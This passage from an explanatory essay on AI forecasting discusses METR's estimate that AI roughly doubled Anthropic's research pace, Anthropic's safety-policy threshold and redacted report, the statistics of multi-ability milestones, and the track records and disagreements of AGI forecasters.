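Some of those doubts suggest that the true figure is lower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the AECI measures easily checked tasks, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Other evidence suggests a higher figure. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, cites signs that some growth rates have risen further and that the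 AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

A few recent models strongly affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR assessed three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and including the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

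METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. People still direct the work, and AI mostly assists them.

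Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls. They estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. If AI does half of a job 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. So staff could be right about the tasks they had in mind even if the company's pace of progress only doubled.

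An earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without it, in meetings and planning as well as coding. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and its wording.

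The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had passed that level. METR calculated a multiple of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

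METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is above or below a threshold of two. A policy with such a threshold needs a rule for uncertain cases, and the cautious rule would be to act unless the evidence shows that the company is below the threshold.

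METR's full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted it heavily. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That concern is reasonable, and withholding the causes also benefits Anthropic commercially. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR had no financial stake in the answer and its staff disagreed among themselves.

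Forecasts depend heavily on this estimate. Progress that would have taken four years at the old pace would take two years if the pace has doubled, but about three years if it is 1.3 times as fast and 16 months if it is three times as fast. If the doubled pace doubled again after a year, the same progress would take 18 months in total. METR isn't confident that progress will stay free of bottlenecks over the next 12 months, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

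### Milestones that need every ability

METR's twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Replacing a researcher or an office worker also takes abilities that are harder to test, and forecasts for each ability separately can look much more optimistic than a forecast for all of them together.

Suppose a milestone needs ten abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. For an even chance of having all ten, each would need a 93% chance. If each arrival date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years, the median date for the complete set is about four and a half years later than the median for any one ability.

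AI abilities are not independent, because more computing power and better training methods improve many of them at once. Correlation changes the answer a great deal:

| Correlation between abilities | Chance of having all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 50% |

These figures assume that a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines whether each ability has arrived. We can derive the figure for 0.5 by giving each ability a random number for its own progress and drawing one more from the same distribution for the obstacles they all share. An ability arrives if its number is larger than the shared one, so all ten arrive only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven. The chance of that is 1/11, or about 9%.

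Benchmark scores in Zhu's data have an average correlation of about 0.8, but forecasters can't just use the 23%. Zhu measured whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, not whether abilities arrive at the same time. The tests also leave out some of the abilities most likely to lag. If nine abilities are almost certain by 2030 and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of all ten can't exceed 20%, however strongly the abilities are correlated.

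Uneven performance has led some forecasters to push their dates back. *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026), which relays a Guardian article, quotes AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray, who saw many people do this during 2025. He argued that AI would need many more practical skills to handle real-world complexity.

If AI systems learn to fix their own weaknesses by automating AI research, the remaining abilities would arrive close together. Their arrival dates would then be much more correlated than past data suggest. Forecasters who expect this to happen can reasonably predict an early date for the complete set of abilities, even though today's models are uneven.

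### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Their forecast for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was also too low, at 57% against a result of 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

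The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and AI experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Models reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

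Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will probably be wrong about all four. The results are good evidence that both groups underestimated progress on mathematics and language tests, but weak evidence about how well they forecast other things. People have also overestimated how much AI helps with work, as programmers in METR's 2025 trial did when they wrongly expected it to save them time.

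Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a better record. In a 2021 blog post, written more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he described the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right up to early 2025. He got the dates wrong for US limits on chip exports and for AI's success at the board game Diplomacy, and he was wrong about a rise in AI-written propaganda. The reviewer was not neutral, because he had worked with Kokotajlo on a new forecast, and one mostly accurate post can't show how often Kokotajlo will be right.

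That new forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives by early 2028. By January 2026 the group had moved fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. In November it moved its dates forward again after reading METR's assessment. thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress this fast at only about 4%.

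A forecast date that moves from 2027 to the early 2030s and back within two years was never precise, although forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. thezvi also objects that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress for months. Anyone who moved a date by years because of METR's assessment had either distrusted the companies or given their statements too little weight.

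*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's accuracy. It also finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because forecasters read the same news and each other's work. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which people then checked and revised.

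### Why current dates differ by decades

People who give dates for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "superintelligence" often mean different events. The AI Futures Project distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, from what it calls top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Others mean the date when AI has large effects on the physical world, or when people can no longer change its course.

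| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
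| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute sets its standard at the 90th percentile of professionals in each occupation. An AI that took over AI research could fall far short of that standard, so comparing the first row with the last two exaggerates the disagreement. But automating all white-collar work is about as demanding as the institute's standard. The forecasts for these two events are still more than 20 years apart, and differences in definition can't explain most of that gap.

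The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The institute's medians are conditional on the event happening before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts give only roughly a 40% chance of it happening by 2050. The panel also answered before METR's assessment, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is underestimating progress.

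The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who cite the survey, attribute the later date partly to the time it takes to put AI to use. But both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Since occupations are made of tasks, the 69-year difference probably comes mostly from how the questions were framed.

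The remaining disagreement is largely about which evidence to trust. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. Naam relies on records from OpenAI and Google, where agents still fail at much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published it. Both findings can be true, since scores can rise twice as fast as before at one company while agents at another still struggle with unclear requests.

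They also differ about what would follow. The AI Futures Project sees "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas, as the main thing AI still lacks for research. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive by then. If the broader AI could also do the research, the forecaster must think it has about a 71% chance of arriving by that date if the AI researcher does (0.5/0.7). Someone who thinks AI would still need years of experience in offices and laboratories could accept the 70% and reject the 50%.

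OpenAI's records and METR's assessment would be easier to reconcile if Anthropic published success rates on real research tasks, sorted by length and type. Later records could also show whether agents were supplying more of the ideas behind new models. The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates are plausible, but without these data there is too little public evidence to make them the default expectation.

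Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several possible dates and decide in advance what would make them revise their plans. Two of their suggested triggers are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If current trends on METR's tests continue, AI would reach the first trigger in 2027. A government that used this trigger would have to decide whether success on METR's tasks was enough or whether AI had to complete real projects.
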